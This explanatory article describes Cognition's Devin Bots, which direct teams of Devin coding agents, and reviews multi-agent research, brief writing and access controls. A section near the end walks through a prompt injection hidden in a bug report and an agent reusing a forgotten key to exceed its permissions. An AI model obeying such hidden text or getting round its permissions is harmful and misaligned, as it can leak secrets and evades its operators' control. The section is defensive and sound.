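# How Devin Bots Coordinate Teams of Devin Agents on Software Projects Lasting Weeks

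## What Devin Bots are and the problem they are meant to solve

Devin Bots are persistent AI agents that run software projects. Cognition, the San Francisco company that makes the AI coding agent Devin, launched them on 17 November 2026. A user gives a Bot a goal, and the Bot splits it into tasks, assigns them to several copies of Devin, and keeps the project moving for days or weeks. It asks people for help when it gets stuck or needs a decision.

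Fortune's launch report, *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026), gives the example of a company that wants an Android version of its iPhone app. A Bot with that goal divides up the work, hands it to Devin agents, and afterwards updates the Android app whenever the iPhone version changes. These updates have no end date, so they suit a persistent agent better than one that stops when its task is done. Dozens of companies had early access, among them Decagon, Fireworks AI and Reducto. A week later, Cognition's Japanese arm presented the product in much the same terms, according to DeveloperZine's *Cognition、目標を受けて複数のDevinを指揮する「Devin Bots」を国内発表* (2026).

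In its launch entry, Cognition calls Bots "always-on Devins with their own identity, memory and permissions". A Bot runs Devin sessions in parallel and keeps each one going until its code is ready to merge into the project. Cognition says the customer's role is to "set the direction and steer when it matters."

### One bug fix, from request to merge

A coding agent is a program built around an AI language model that can write and run code. It opens files, changes them, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again. Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette*, a guide to using Devin in the workplace chat program Slack, includes a small repair that shows how an agent fits into a team's ordinary work.

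A team member called Aidan tagged Devin in a Slack channel and asked it to look at a web application whose titles were badly truncated when all the side panels were open. Tagging Devin starts a session, which is one run of Devin on one task, with its own history and its own virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software and isolated from others, so Devin can install things, break things and start again without affecting anyone's laptop. According to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Devin starts Windows, Mac or Linux machines as a job requires, tests its work in a browser and records itself clicking through the result.

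Devin found the cause in the application's repository, which stores the project's files and the history of every change to them. The bar at the top of the page limited the title to 140 pixels whenever a particular panel was open, so the title was cut off after about two words even when there was room for more. Devin removed the limit so the title could use the full width.

At 4:56, three minutes after the request, Devin opened a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before it joins the main code. Meanwhile, a colleague had asked that the page also look good on mobile phones. Devin updates a pull request as such messages arrive, and here it also posted a video of the fix working.

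In most teams, opening a pull request starts continuous integration (CI), a series of automatic tests and checks of the proposed change. If one fails, someone has to find out why and fix the code. Devin already did this by default before Bots appeared. Cognition's *Devin release notes for 2026* (2026) include a 13 November entry on a setting that lets administrators turn it off. Once the checks pass and a reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the pull request, adding the changes to the main code.

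Cognition picked this thread to advertise its product, so three minutes is probably faster than usual. The sequence of steps is normal practice, though, with or without an AI agent. The people involved only had to report the fault in one sentence, make one remark about phones, and look at the result.

### Ten agents and one engineer

Suppose an engineer has to build an Android app with ten Devins. She has to write ten briefs, each with enough background for an agent that knows nothing about the other nine, and then answer questions from all ten. Someone also has to work out which tasks must finish before others can start. For example, the sign-in screen, the payment page and the notifications may all depend on the same code for storing user accounts.

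Two agents on separate machines can each produce a sound change, yet the changes can still conflict because both edited the same lines or because one renamed a function that the other uses. Version control tools flag the first kind of conflict, but the second may show up only when someone combines the changes and tests them together. When ten changes come back, they form 45 pairs, any of which could conflict in this way.

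Suppose, as an invented example, that each task takes an agent two hours and needs 20 minutes of the engineer's time for briefing, answering questions and checking. In an eight-hour day she has time for 24 tasks, which is enough to keep six agents busy. If she has ten agents, the other four add nothing. If a coordinating agent took over enough of her work to leave five minutes per task, she could keep 24 agents busy. But if she spends 15 of the 20 minutes checking code because she won't accept it unread, and the coordinator takes over only the other five, she can keep only eight busy.

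This limit is the coordination bottleneck, and the case for Bots is that software can take over most of the work that causes it. Cognition has held a version of that view for some time. *Do it all with Devin* (2026), its announcement of a funding round in September, describes the company's founding belief that engineers should "operate more like architects and delegate execution to swarms of agents".

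*Devin can now Manage Devins* (Cognition, 2026) advises against giving a whole project to a single Devin, although doing so would avoid the need for coordination. According to Cognition, when one agent handles too many things in a session, material from earlier tasks piles up in the text the model has to work from, the agent loses focus, and the quality of each piece suffers. This is an observation about Cognition's own product, presented without measurements. If it is right, large projects need several agents with narrow tasks, and narrower tasks require more coordination.

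Cognition says that Bots break down the goal, run the sessions and see each pull request through until it is ready to merge. That covers the ten briefs and most of the chasing on the engineer's list. A Bot still contacts people when it is blocked or needs a decision, so the engineer still gets questions, but from one agent instead of ten. Reconciling the results is documented for an older feature, in which an ordinary Devin session manages others and resolves conflicts between them, and it is reasonable to infer that Bots do the same. Bots may not take over the checking, because Cognition says only that they get pull requests "ready to merge", not who decides to merge them or how closely that person reads the code first.

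Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, told Shao that as models improve, engineers need more ways to direct them and inspect what they produce. With a Bot, an engineer might set priorities, explain how the team uses its project board, agree on a schedule for progress reports, or ask for a recording of the Bot testing its code. Wu has a commercial reason to argue this. Cognition buys models from companies that also compete with it, and its customers would have less reason to pay for Devin if better models made the surrounding product unnecessary. Still, his argument fits the arithmetic above, in which faster agents only bring the engineer to her limit sooner.

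### From Devin to Devin Bots

Wu (2024) presented the original agent on 12 March 2024 in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Devin had a command line, a code editor and a browser inside an isolated computing environment, and Wu said it could plan and carry out engineering tasks that required thousands of decisions. It could work on a task independently and return a result, at a time when most programmers knew AI as a tool that suggested the next few lines of code. Anyone who wanted several Devins to work on one project had to direct them personally.

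MultiDevin, Cognition's early attempt at a team of agents, had one "manager" Devin and up to ten "workers", according to an undated Cognition guide. The user uploaded a spreadsheet of tasks, all in the same repository, and wrote one prompt shared by all the workers, which included the criteria for success. Each worker took one task and, by default, counted as failed if it had not finished within 30 minutes. The manager then combined only the successful changes into one pull request, so that one or two failures did not block the others.

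Cognition recommended MultiDevin for long backlogs of small jobs, such as clearing warnings from an automatic code checker. Each task had to make sense on its own, and success had to be easy to define. This avoided the hard parts of coordination, because a person had already divided the work before it reached the manager, and the tasks were independent and could be done in any order.

On 19 March 2026, Cognition introduced managed Devins, which let Devin divide the work as well. A user describes a large task to an ordinary session, which becomes the coordinator. It splits the task, starts a full Devin session for each piece and compiles the results. These sessions are the managed Devins, which Cognition's documentation also calls child sessions. A person can open any of them to inspect the work or send a message. The coordinator can correct a child session partway through, stop one that has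 gone off track, and monitor how many Agent Compute Units (ACUs), the unit Cognition uses to measure and bill Devin's work, each one uses. It can also schedule messages to itself so that it checks on progress later.

Cognition suggested large but finite jobs for managed Devins, such as replacing an icon library throughout an application, testing every page in a new colour scheme, or auditing a codebase's packages for vulnerabilities, ten at a time. The coordinator has nothing left to manage once it has compiled its report on such a job.

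Cognition bought the Interaction Company, which had made an AI assistant called Poke, in July 2026 and published its welcome to the startup on 23 July. Shao reports that Bots incorporate the startup's technology but doesn't name the parts. Messaging is a fair guess, since people can text a Bot, phone it or add it to a group chat.

Cognition was also removing the need for a person to start each piece of work. By September teams could use automations, rules that start a Devin session when something happens or at a set time. Real Python, a site for programmers, lists triggers including activity in Slack and issue trackers, incident alerts and recurring schedules. From 11 November, six days before Bots launched, Devin could also set reminders to wake itself later, even in sessions that an automation had started.

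By mid-November, a Devin session could already divide a task, supervise other sessions, respond to failed tests and wake itself up. Cognition even advertises ordinary Devin as an agent that won't stop until the pull request is ready to merge, which is close to what it promises for Bots. Bots add continuity. A session is limited to one task, while a Bot is responsible for a goal and, according to Cognition, retains context about it across weeks. Several colleagues can work with the same Bot. According to Cognition's Slack instructions, a Bot can have its own name in Slack, separate from Devin's, so a team can address the one that handles its Android app, for example.

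Customers can set up a Bot by describing the outcome they want or by starting from a template, such as a QA engineer (a tester), a code reviewer or an on-call engineer who responds to faults. These ongoing roles show what Cognition expects people to use a Bot for. A later template, DevinDash, orders food through the delivery service DoorDash, so Bots are a broader category than the launch publicity suggests.

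### What is public about how Bots work

Each session a Bot runs has its own cloud machine, and Wu told Shao that this keeps Bots away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. Administrators decide which repositories and tools a Bot can reach, and a Bot can have its own budget. Network controls are meant to stop unauthorised data transfers, including after a prompt injection, in which an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads. Bots also select AI models for planning, design and operating a computer, and send routine code to faster, cheaper models.

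Release notes published since the launch give more details. Cognition refines each Bot's memory nightly, under rules written for Bots. Users who share Bots with a group can allow those Bots to message one another. A Bot can write its own automations, and a company can require a person to approve them before the Bot saves them.

The launch entry leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know before trusting a Bot with a long project. Cognition does not explain there how a Bot decides where to divide a goal, how it orders dependent tasks, how many sessions it can run at once, or when it asks a person instead of deciding itself. The note on nightly memory refinement does not describe what a Bot keeps or discards.

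Cognition has published much more about managed Devins than about Bots. Bots may well use the same system, since in both cases one agent directs full Devin sessions on separate machines, but the launch entry does not confirm this. The inference is fairly safe for how a Bot divides a single batch of work and weaker for the third week of a project, when a Bot has to use what it retained from the first two. Cognition designed managed Devins to start each task fresh.

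## Deciding whether a project suits a team of agents

A team of agents costs more than one agent and can fail in ways one agent can't, so it makes sense to start with the simplest arrangement that will do the job. Devin offers four: a single session, a session that manages other sessions, a session that starts on a schedule or in response to an event, and a Bot.

### Four ways to give Devin work

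A single session suits a job with one clear result, such as fixing the truncated titles. The customer pays for one agent's work and reviews one pull request. A single session can also suit a large job if each step depends on the one before, because extra agents would only wait for each other.

A session that manages others suits a large job with many similar parts. Cognition recommends managed Devins for migrations, writing tests across many modules and parallel research. According to the documentation, Devin divides large tasks automatically when that makes sense, and by default it starts the child sessions without asking. Users who want to review each batch first have to turn off "Auto-approve child sessions". Each child session adds to the bill because it starts fresh and has to read the relevant code, although the coordinator can set an ACU limit for each one. The user talks to one coordinator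 but still has to review everything the child sessions produce.

A scheduled or triggered session suits a small recurring job, such as a nightly test run or a daily health check. Each run may cost little, but the total depends on how often the automation runs, and an automation triggered by every bug report may also run on duplicates. A failed run may go unnoticed because nobody specifically asked for it. Users can choose which notifications a schedule sends, and should ideally do so at the start.

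A Bot suits a goal that outlasts any one task. In its December funding announcement, Cognition (2026) says that Bots already keep Android apps matched to their iPhone versions, turn every bug report into a released fix and hold "P99 latency" under 150 milliseconds, meaning that 99 of every 100 requests get an answer within that time. An automation could handle many of the bug reports without a Bot, because most are unrelated. The latency target is harder to meet with unconnected sessions, because one week's fix may cause the next week's slowdown, and an agent that remembers the fix is more likely to find the cause.

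A Bot can start work that nobody asked for that day, so it can run up unexpected costs. Wu told Shao that developers will especially want to control costs with Bots, because Bots do far more work than earlier products. Someone also has to decide beforehand which changes a Bot can make without approval. That effort is worthwhile when later work depends on a memory of earlier work. If the project is large but finite, managed Devins can do it in parallel and then stop.

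### Whether the parts depend on each other

The choice between one agent and several depends mostly on whether each agent can do its part without knowing the others' decisions, and less on the size of the project.

Cognition's documentation for managed Devins describes a migration of 50 files from REST to GraphQL, two ways for an application to request data from a server. Devin groups the files into independent packages and starts one session per package. Each session needs the old form, the new form and the conversion rules, all of which the coordinator can supply before any session starts. If one agent does something unusual in its files, the other files should still work.

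Suppose a company wants to offer family accounts in an app where each account has always belonged to one person. Sign-in, payments and notifications all read the same account record. The agent working on sign-in gives every family member a separate email address. The payments agent keeps one address per account and sends receipts there. The notifications agent uses whichever address it finds first. Each change passes its own tests, and the three merge without a conflict because they touch different files. Then the parents' payment reminders start going to their ten-year-old. Each agent made a reasonable choice, but nobody had told them which address belonged to whom.

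Adding agents to this project would make it worse. One agent, or a person, should first settle the account record and merge that change. The remaining work would then be much more like the migration, since every session could read the decision in the code.

Most projects combine independent work with shared decisions. Even converting the 50 files involves a few shared decisions, such as what the user sees when a request fails. Converting two or three files first and putting the resulting pattern into every brief settles many of these decisions. In its sample prompt for an icon migration, Cognition similarly has Devin write reusable instructions before starting any managed Devins.

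Writing the briefs is a good way to find out whether a project can be split among agents. If a brief has to include the instruction "use whatever format the payments agent chooses", that part of the project should wait until the payments agent has chosen.

### Yan's argument against agent teams

One of the best-known arguments against teams of coding agents came from Cognition itself. In June 2025 Walden Yan, its co-founder and chief product officer, argued in the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents working apart make conflicting decisions without stating them. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) summarises a session in which he explained his reasoning.

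His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another makes the bird. Each has only the main agent's instructions, so the first may produce scenery that belongs in a Mario game while the second draws a bird from a different game.

Yan didn't think better briefs would be enough. By the time a main agent delegates something, it has read files and had questions answered, and a brief leaves most of that out. Giving the other agents the full record helps, but agents working at the same time still can't see each other's decisions, and almost anything an agent does may involve a decision about style or how one piece of code will call another.

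Yan preferred to have agents work in sequence, each with a record of everything done before it. This is slower, and on a long task the record becomes too long for a model to read at once. Cognition had trained a separate model to compress it. Yan also pointed out that two other coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, limited their helper agents to reading code, which avoids conflicting edits.

Engineers who work well together keep track of what their colleagues know and need to hear. Yan thought models could not yet do this, but he expected the problem to ease as they improved.

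Six months after that session, Cognition released managed Devins, which write code in parallel. Cognition meant them to avoid the long record that builds up in a single session, a weakness Yan had already acknowledged in his preferred design. Yan had advised letting helpers see everything the main agent had seen, but each managed Devin starts with a "clean slate," which Cognition now presents as an advantage. The coordinator, however, can read the full record of each child session, so it can discover that two of them made incompatible choices.

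Bots meet some of Yan's other requirements. He thought a system should feel to its user like one continuous decision-maker, and a Bot gives people one agent to talk to. He also said agents lacked the skill of knowing when to consult a human, and Cognition says Bots ask when they need a decision. Memory may also help, because a Bot that remembers last week's decision about the account record could put it in this week's briefs.

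That only works for decisions that have already reached the Bot. Cognition has not confirmed that Bots run their sessions as managed Devins do, but if they do, two sessions that start on the same morning work on isolated machines and can still make the conflicting choices Yan described. The design makes such conflicts easier to find and repair, but avoiding them still depends on how the Bot divides the work.

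### What happens when agents share a codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing Yan's argument directly. It used 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task gave two agents one feature each to implement, and the features were compatible but affected overlapping or connected code. The agents worked in separate environments and could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if their changes merged and the result passed the tests for both features.

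Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent building one of two features, succeeded on 25% of the tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often.

Messages helped the pairs avoid editing the same lines, but did not significantly raise their success rate. One pair agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code would use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to an agent disregarding what it had been told about its partner's work. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others, but this may be because better-organised pairs were more likely to plan.

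A smaller trial on 46 tasks tested larger groups. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each additional agent adds another feature that has to work. If two agents succeed together 68.6% of the time, each succeeds about 83% of the time on its own, and four such agents would all succeed about 47% of the time. The actual 30% suggests that agents in larger groups also interfered with each other's work.

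The pairs of agents in CooperBench had no coordinator and worked on features chosen to overlap. A migration with files divided sensibly among the agents should go much better. The family accounts project would be a lot like CooperBench if several agents worked on it at once.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on different types of work. It tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set, and allowed teams and single agents the same total number of steps. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. One agent could read company filings while another read news about regulation, and neither had to wait. On a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent made one item in three steps. For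 the same item, a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

Kim and colleagues also used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults from open-source projects. Single agents fixed 52.2% of them, teams with a coordinator 50.6%, and teams whose members had no contact 44.4%. Each of the eight models was tested on only 20 faults, so teams with a coordinator fixed just two or three fewer than single agents in 160 attempts. That difference is too small to show that a coordinator does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Across the experiments, teams with a coordinator used nearly four times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, as single agents. Fixing one fault usually means changing a few lines in one place, so there is little work to divide among agents.

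The strongest models in these two experiments, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and several generations have followed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to *RealCLI* (2026), and has since added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The success rates in the experiments are a poor guide to how well current agents perform. But even with a better model, an agent still can't take account of a decision that another agent hasn't yet shared.

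### Newer models and larger jobs

Building a whole program leaves more work to divide than fixing one fault, and how that work is divided can decide whether a team helps. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) tests a method that keeps tightly connected files with the same agent. On DevEval, a set of programming projects, the method passed 68.1% of tests, against 56.8% for one agent working in sequence, and it took 45% less time and cost 28% less. When agents were given separate files without regard to these connections, they passed 57.7%, took as long as one agent and cost 44% more, because they wrote pieces that didn't fit together and had to redo them. Claude Code's own agent teams, which organised themselves, finished faster than the single agent but passed only 54.1%. The researchers were testing their own method, so the results may overstate its advantage. The poor result for the file-by-file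 split fits Yan's argument.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested much newer models in an arrangement close to managed Devins. A main agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could start up to 20 helpers. It decided how to divide the work and combined the results. Each task was to build a complete program or library, which the researchers scored with tests the agents couldn't see. The results below are averages over 30 randomly chosen tasks from ProgramBench, where the agents had to recreate a program they could run but whose code they couldn't read.

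| Model | Tests passed: one agent | Tests passed: team | Cost: one agent | Cost: team | Minutes: one agent | Minutes: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 | 39 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 | 18 | 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 | 61 | 52 |

The costs for the two newer models are calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they show differences in token use rather than actual bills. The team scored slightly higher every time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about seven points on average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, one program accounts for more than half of the team's lead. When Lyu and colleagues compared scores at equal cost, the single agent did as well as the team or better.

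More surprisingly, the teams saved little time. The ProgramBench tests run the whole program, so none pass until an agent writes the file that connects the modules, and the team's main agent typically wrote that file later than a single agent did. On NL2Repo, a set of Python libraries whose tests check modules separately, the GPT-5.6 Sol team had passed 47.2% of tests after five minutes, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. By the end, the team had passed 70.6% and the single agent 67.7%. The team finished in 19 minutes instead of 27 but cost 3.8 times as much. For customers who need a complete working application, assembling the modules will probably use up some of the time that parallel work saves.

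Teams helped more on hard programs, partly because single agents stopped too early. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent declared the work finished with 47% of the tests passing, while the team reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code, the single agent reached 75%. Across 16 hard tasks, this instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while using a team raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. Someone with a difficult job for Devin could reasonably try a single session with detailed instructions for checking before paying for ten sessions.

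The same instruction did little for the two newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for longer before stopping, and its teams gained only 2.8 points on the 16 hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues conclude that teams help less on hard work as single agents improve. There is some doubt about this, because on the ten hard tasks in their random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

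They also tested something close to Cognition's claim that long sessions lose focus. They took code from agents that had been working for 8 to 12 hours and either resumed the old session or gave the code to a new one, with further restarts every three hours. In all six comparisons, the new sessions made faster progress during the first hour. In one of them, the resumed GPT-6.1 Sol agent spent that hour on syntax highlighting, the only unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. New sessions checked a wider range of features and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, the final scores were close.

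This supports Cognition's claim about focus but weakens the case for teams, because a single agent can get the same benefit by restarting with an empty history. Devin users can do that by opening a new session on the same repository.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens when about eight worked together, but the total kept rising as the team grew, so eight agents are not necessarily the cheapest team for finishing an application. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) compares teams that built an instant-messaging application from scratch. Choosing a different model saved more money than most changes to the team could. The best team using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97 out of 100 and spent about $654, while the best team using GPT-5.5 scored 96 and spent $138.

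None of these experiments used Devin, and the longest runs lasted hours. The results are useful for deciding whether to split a batch of work among several agents, but they can't show whether a Bot's memory is worth paying for over several weeks.

### Dots and Duet

Companies that want a persistent agent can also get one from model developers. OpenAI's Dots is an always-on, general-purpose agent that works with Codex to run teams of agents on software tasks. Anthropic's Duet is similar and can work with Claude Code. Both act across a user's connected apps, whereas Cognition designed Bots specifically for software development, as Shao reports.

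Wu told Shao that Cognition's advantage is that it doesn't depend on any single lab's models. Devin combines models from outside labs with Cognition's own, which Wu said do software engineering and code review at lower cost. He implied that Dots and Duet depend on their makers' models. But at least one of the underlying tools can run other companies' models, since Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Code with Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, neither of which comes from Anthropic. Buyers who want to avoid depending on one supplier would need to find out whether Duet also allows this.

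Mixing models doesn't always save money, either. Lyu and colleagues also tried teams in which GPT-5.6 Sol directed helpers running the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. These teams cost far less than all-Sol teams but more than a single Sol agent, which scored about two points higher. A Bot picks models according to the type of work, which may make better use of cheap models. A customer can check whether a Bot saves money by giving it and a single session the same small job and comparing the bills.

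## Giving a Bot its goal, its access and its budget

Before a Bot starts, the customer has to decide what its goal is, who can instruct it, which systems it can reach and how much it can spend. These decisions need more care than for a single session, because they apply for weeks while the Bot works mostly unwatched.

### The goal

A brief for a Bot can usefully cover what Wu suggested to Shao: priorities, the project board, progress reports and proof of testing. Wu compared this way of working to his own office, where engineers discuss requirements, look at diagrams and try out what their colleagues have built. A Bot can start without these instructions, but then it has to guess.

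Suppose the company with the iPhone app writes this brief:

> Build an Android version of our iPhone app and keep it up to date. Make sure it's high quality and well tested.

The iPhone app accepts Apple Pay, which Android phones don't have. The Bot could add Google Pay, offer only a card form or leave payments for later, and the brief gives it no reason to prefer one. "Up to date" isn't clear either. If the iPhone team tries a new home screen on a tenth of its users for a week, the Bot might rebuild the screen for Android on Tuesday and remove it the following Monday. It might also copy the iPhone app's faults, because that would keep the two apps the same.

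A stronger brief for the same project might read:

> Build an Android version of our iPhone app and keep the two matched. Start with sign-in, payments and notifications. Offer Google Pay where the iPhone app offers Apple Pay. Ignore iPhone features that we haven't released to everyone. When you have to choose, put correct payments first, then matching the iPhone app, then speed. Report faults in the iPhone app instead of copying them. Don't change the server code. If Android needs a server change, ask Priya. Take work only from the "Ready" column of the Android board. Move a card to "In review" when its pull request has passed every check. If an iPhone change has no card, add one under "Proposed" and wait for us to move it. Post in #android on Mondays and Thursdays about what merged, what is stuck and what you need from us. Ask at once about anything that affects payments or customer data.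 Decide spacing and colours yourself. With each pull request, send a recording of the feature on an Android emulator, starting from a fresh install. For payments, include a card that the bank declines. List anything you didn't test.

The second brief settles the Apple Pay question and specifies which aim the Bot should give up when two conflict. The rule about the "Ready" column also limits spending, since a change to the iPhone app isn't enough for the Bot to begin a large job. The brief separates the decisions people want to make from the ones they would be annoyed to be asked about.

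The request for proof is specific because a recording of one successful payment shows very little about failed ones. It is also realistic, since Cognition's *Devin Docs* include guides to running Android apps on a full emulator (a simulated phone) inside a Devin session and to how Devin tests its changes after opening a pull request and sends recordings. It's still worth asking for the recordings. According to release notes from before the Bot launch, sessions started by automations used to skip this end-to-end testing, and Cognition changed them to offer a "Test the app" button instead.

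For ordinary sessions, Cognition recommends clearly scoped tasks with a well-defined end, short prompts and as few different tasks per session as possible. A Bot's goal may have no end, so this advice fits the tasks the Bot passes on to its sessions better than the goal itself. Rules that every session needs, such as how the app stores amounts of money, can go in an AGENTS.md file in the repository. Devin loads such files automatically, up to 16 KiB, or very roughly 2,500 words of English. Cognition documents this for Devin, and it should also work for a Bot's sessions if they start in the same way.

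A brief can't enforce its instructions, however. The Bot could misunderstand "Don't change the server code" or lose track of it in week three. If the rule must hold, an administrator should not give the Bot access to the server repository.

### Who can talk to the Bot

Colleagues can mention a Bot by its own Slack handle or send it a direct message. Cognition's separate Slack setup guide covers administrator approval and permissions, so a team will probably need an administrator's help. Several colleagues can also share a Bot over iMessage.

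The "Who can message" setting controls who can reach a Bot in Slack. One option is "Anyone in your Slack workspace", which Cognition has extended to customers on Enterprise Grid, Slack's version for large companies with several connected workspaces. This option may suit a Bot that collects bug reports, but a short list of people is safer for one that can edit payment code, because anyone who can message it may be able to influence its work.

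Cognition is gradually introducing a similar control for ordinary Devin sessions, and it is off by default. When it is on, Devin still replies in the Slack channel where the session began, but only people with access to the session can instruct it. If anyone else replies, Devin offers to add them with one click. This is convenient, but someone in a hurry could easily give a whole team access just to settle one question.

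Two people who share a Bot can also ask it for opposite things. A marketing manager may want the Android app released on Friday while an engineer wants to wait for a payment fix. The stronger brief partly settles this by putting correct payments above speed, but it should also name someone who can change the priorities. Naming Priya is useful because Devin keeps a "phonebook" that matches each member's accounts in Slack, code hosts and issue trackers. Cognition describes this for Devin generally, and a Bot would need something like it to find the right Priya.

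### What the Bot can reach

Administrators can grant a Bot access to repositories and tools. The Android Bot needs the Android repository, the iPhone repository for comparison, and the project board. It doesn't need the company's payroll software, even if the person who set up the Bot has access to it.

New access rules make this separation stricter. They limit a shared Bot to the repositories and other resources that someone explicitly gives it, and the Bot doesn't inherit its users' access on GitHub or GitLab. The rules are off by default, so a company has to ask its Cognition representative to turn them on.

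Connections to outside services often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents work with other software. Administrators can set each MCP tool to "Allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". For a project board, they might allow the agent to read and move cards, require approval to delete a card, and block it from inviting new members. Cognition documents these settings for Devin. The settings probably apply to Bots too, since Bots work through Devin sessions.

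The approval card for a tool has options to allow it for the current session or always. "Always" can cover all of one person's sessions or everyone in the organisation, and the card shows which. Someone tired of answering the same question from ten sessions may be tempted to choose "always". It's better to make this decision during setup, when the company can consider the whole project and nobody is waiting for an answer.

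The company needs to decide separately whether the automations a Bot writes for itself require approval, because a bad automation, unlike a bad edit to a single change, keeps starting sessions until someone notices. Each Bot has an "Auto-approve automations" switch, and an enterprise administrator can impose the setting on all Bots. For the Android Bot, the company could sensibly turn auto-approval off for at least the first few weeks. Merge approval is separate, and Cognition advises customers to use branch protection, a code host setting that prevents Devin from merging until the required checks pass.

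The separate cloud computers matter because an engineer's laptop may hold saved passwords, keys to live servers and a browser already signed in to the company's bank. A program running on that laptop might find any of these while looking for something else. A Bot on a cloud machine starts with only what people give it, and if it breaks something there, the engineer's own files are unaffected.

Devin can cross this boundary with Local Hands, a feature that lets a cloud session run commands and edit files on a user's computer. According to Cognition's guide to Devin's command-line tool, the user approves each action. But Local Hands also has Smart and Bypass modes. In the command-line tool itself, Smart uses a fast model to decide which actions are safe to run without asking the user, and Bypass approves everything. The modes presumably work the same way in Local Hands. Since the launch, Cognition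 has disabled both modes for any Bot that outsiders can reach, directly or through another Bot. Teams that chose a cloud agent to protect their laptops should leave both modes off.

The Bot still needs some credentials, such as a key for the payment provider. If the provider offers a test account, the Bot should use it, because a mistake there moves no real money. Cognition recommends storing credentials in its Secrets feature, so that nobody pastes them into a message. For cloud services such as Amazon Web Services, Devin can also use short-lived access instead of a permanent key.

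### Instructions hidden in a bug report

Suppose anyone can report a fault in the app, and the Bot reads the reports. Someone reports that the app crashes when the user turns the phone sideways. Below that, in white text on a white background, they ask any AI agent reading the report to add a penguin to the welcome screen and leave the change out of its summary.

A person sees only the crash report, but the Bot receives all of the text. It has to recognize that the first part describes a problem and the second is a stranger's attempt to give it orders. If it gets this wrong, it will add a penguin to the next version of the app. This prompt injection is harmless, but a malicious one might contain instructions to send the payment key to a web address, or to write an automation that sends new customer records there every night.

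A Bot's network controls are meant to block such transfers. The documentation gives more detail about the controls for ordinary Devin sessions, and Bots probably use the same system. Administrators can create a security profile, which restricts a session's access to the network, MCP tools and git, the software that records and shares code changes. A profile includes a list of permitted web domains. If Devin needs another site, it asks, and a person can approve the request from Slack or Microsoft Teams. In Teams, the person can approve it for the current session only or, where applicable, change the profile.

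The payment key could still leak through a permitted site. For example, a Bot that can post on GitHub could put the key in a public comment, which is a good reason to restrict git and MCP tools as well as web addresses. Profiles can also make Devin ask before it displays images from other sites. Displaying an image sends a request to the site that hosts it, and an attacker can put stolen information in the image's address.

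No single control deals with every version of the attack. In the table below, "Devin" marks a control that Cognition documents for Devin or its sessions, so its use with Bots is an inference.

| Control | Damage it limits | What could still happen | Documented for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository access | Changes to unrelated code | The penguin appears in the Android app | Bots |
| Separate cloud computer | Theft of passwords and keys from laptops | The Bot misuses a key that someone gave it | Bots |
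| Network controls | Sending data to an attacker's site | Data leaves through a permitted site | Bots; details for Devin |
| MCP tool permissions | Harmful actions in connected services | A person approves a harmful request | Devin |
| Approval of automations | Harmful instructions that keep running | The Bot makes a harmful change once | Bots |
| Branch protection | Merging before the required checks pass | The penguin passes every check | Devin |

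Nothing in the table stops the Bot from believing the hidden message, but a team can reduce how many such messages the Bot reads. Devin's automations can run a script that checks each incoming event before a session starts and skips unwanted ones. The company could use such a script to hold back reports from strangers until an employee has read them, although the employee wouldn't see white text either unless the script removed the formatting.

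An agent can also exceed its permissions without an attacker or any hostile intent of its own. A coding agent is useful partly because it looks for another way when the first one fails. It should try a different version of a library that won't install, for example. But if the payment test server rejects its key, it should stop and ask. It might instead find an old key in a forgotten file and, if the key still works, use it to finish the task.

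Over several weeks, a Bot meets more obstacles than a single session does, and people grant it more exceptions. Someone allows a website in week one, someone else adds a key in week two, and by week five nobody remembers why the Bot has either. The company should prefer approvals that end with the session, and should review the remaining permissions whenever the work changes. For example, the Android Bot needs the key to the test payment account while it builds payments, but an administrator can remove the key once the Bot moves on to notifications.

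### The budget

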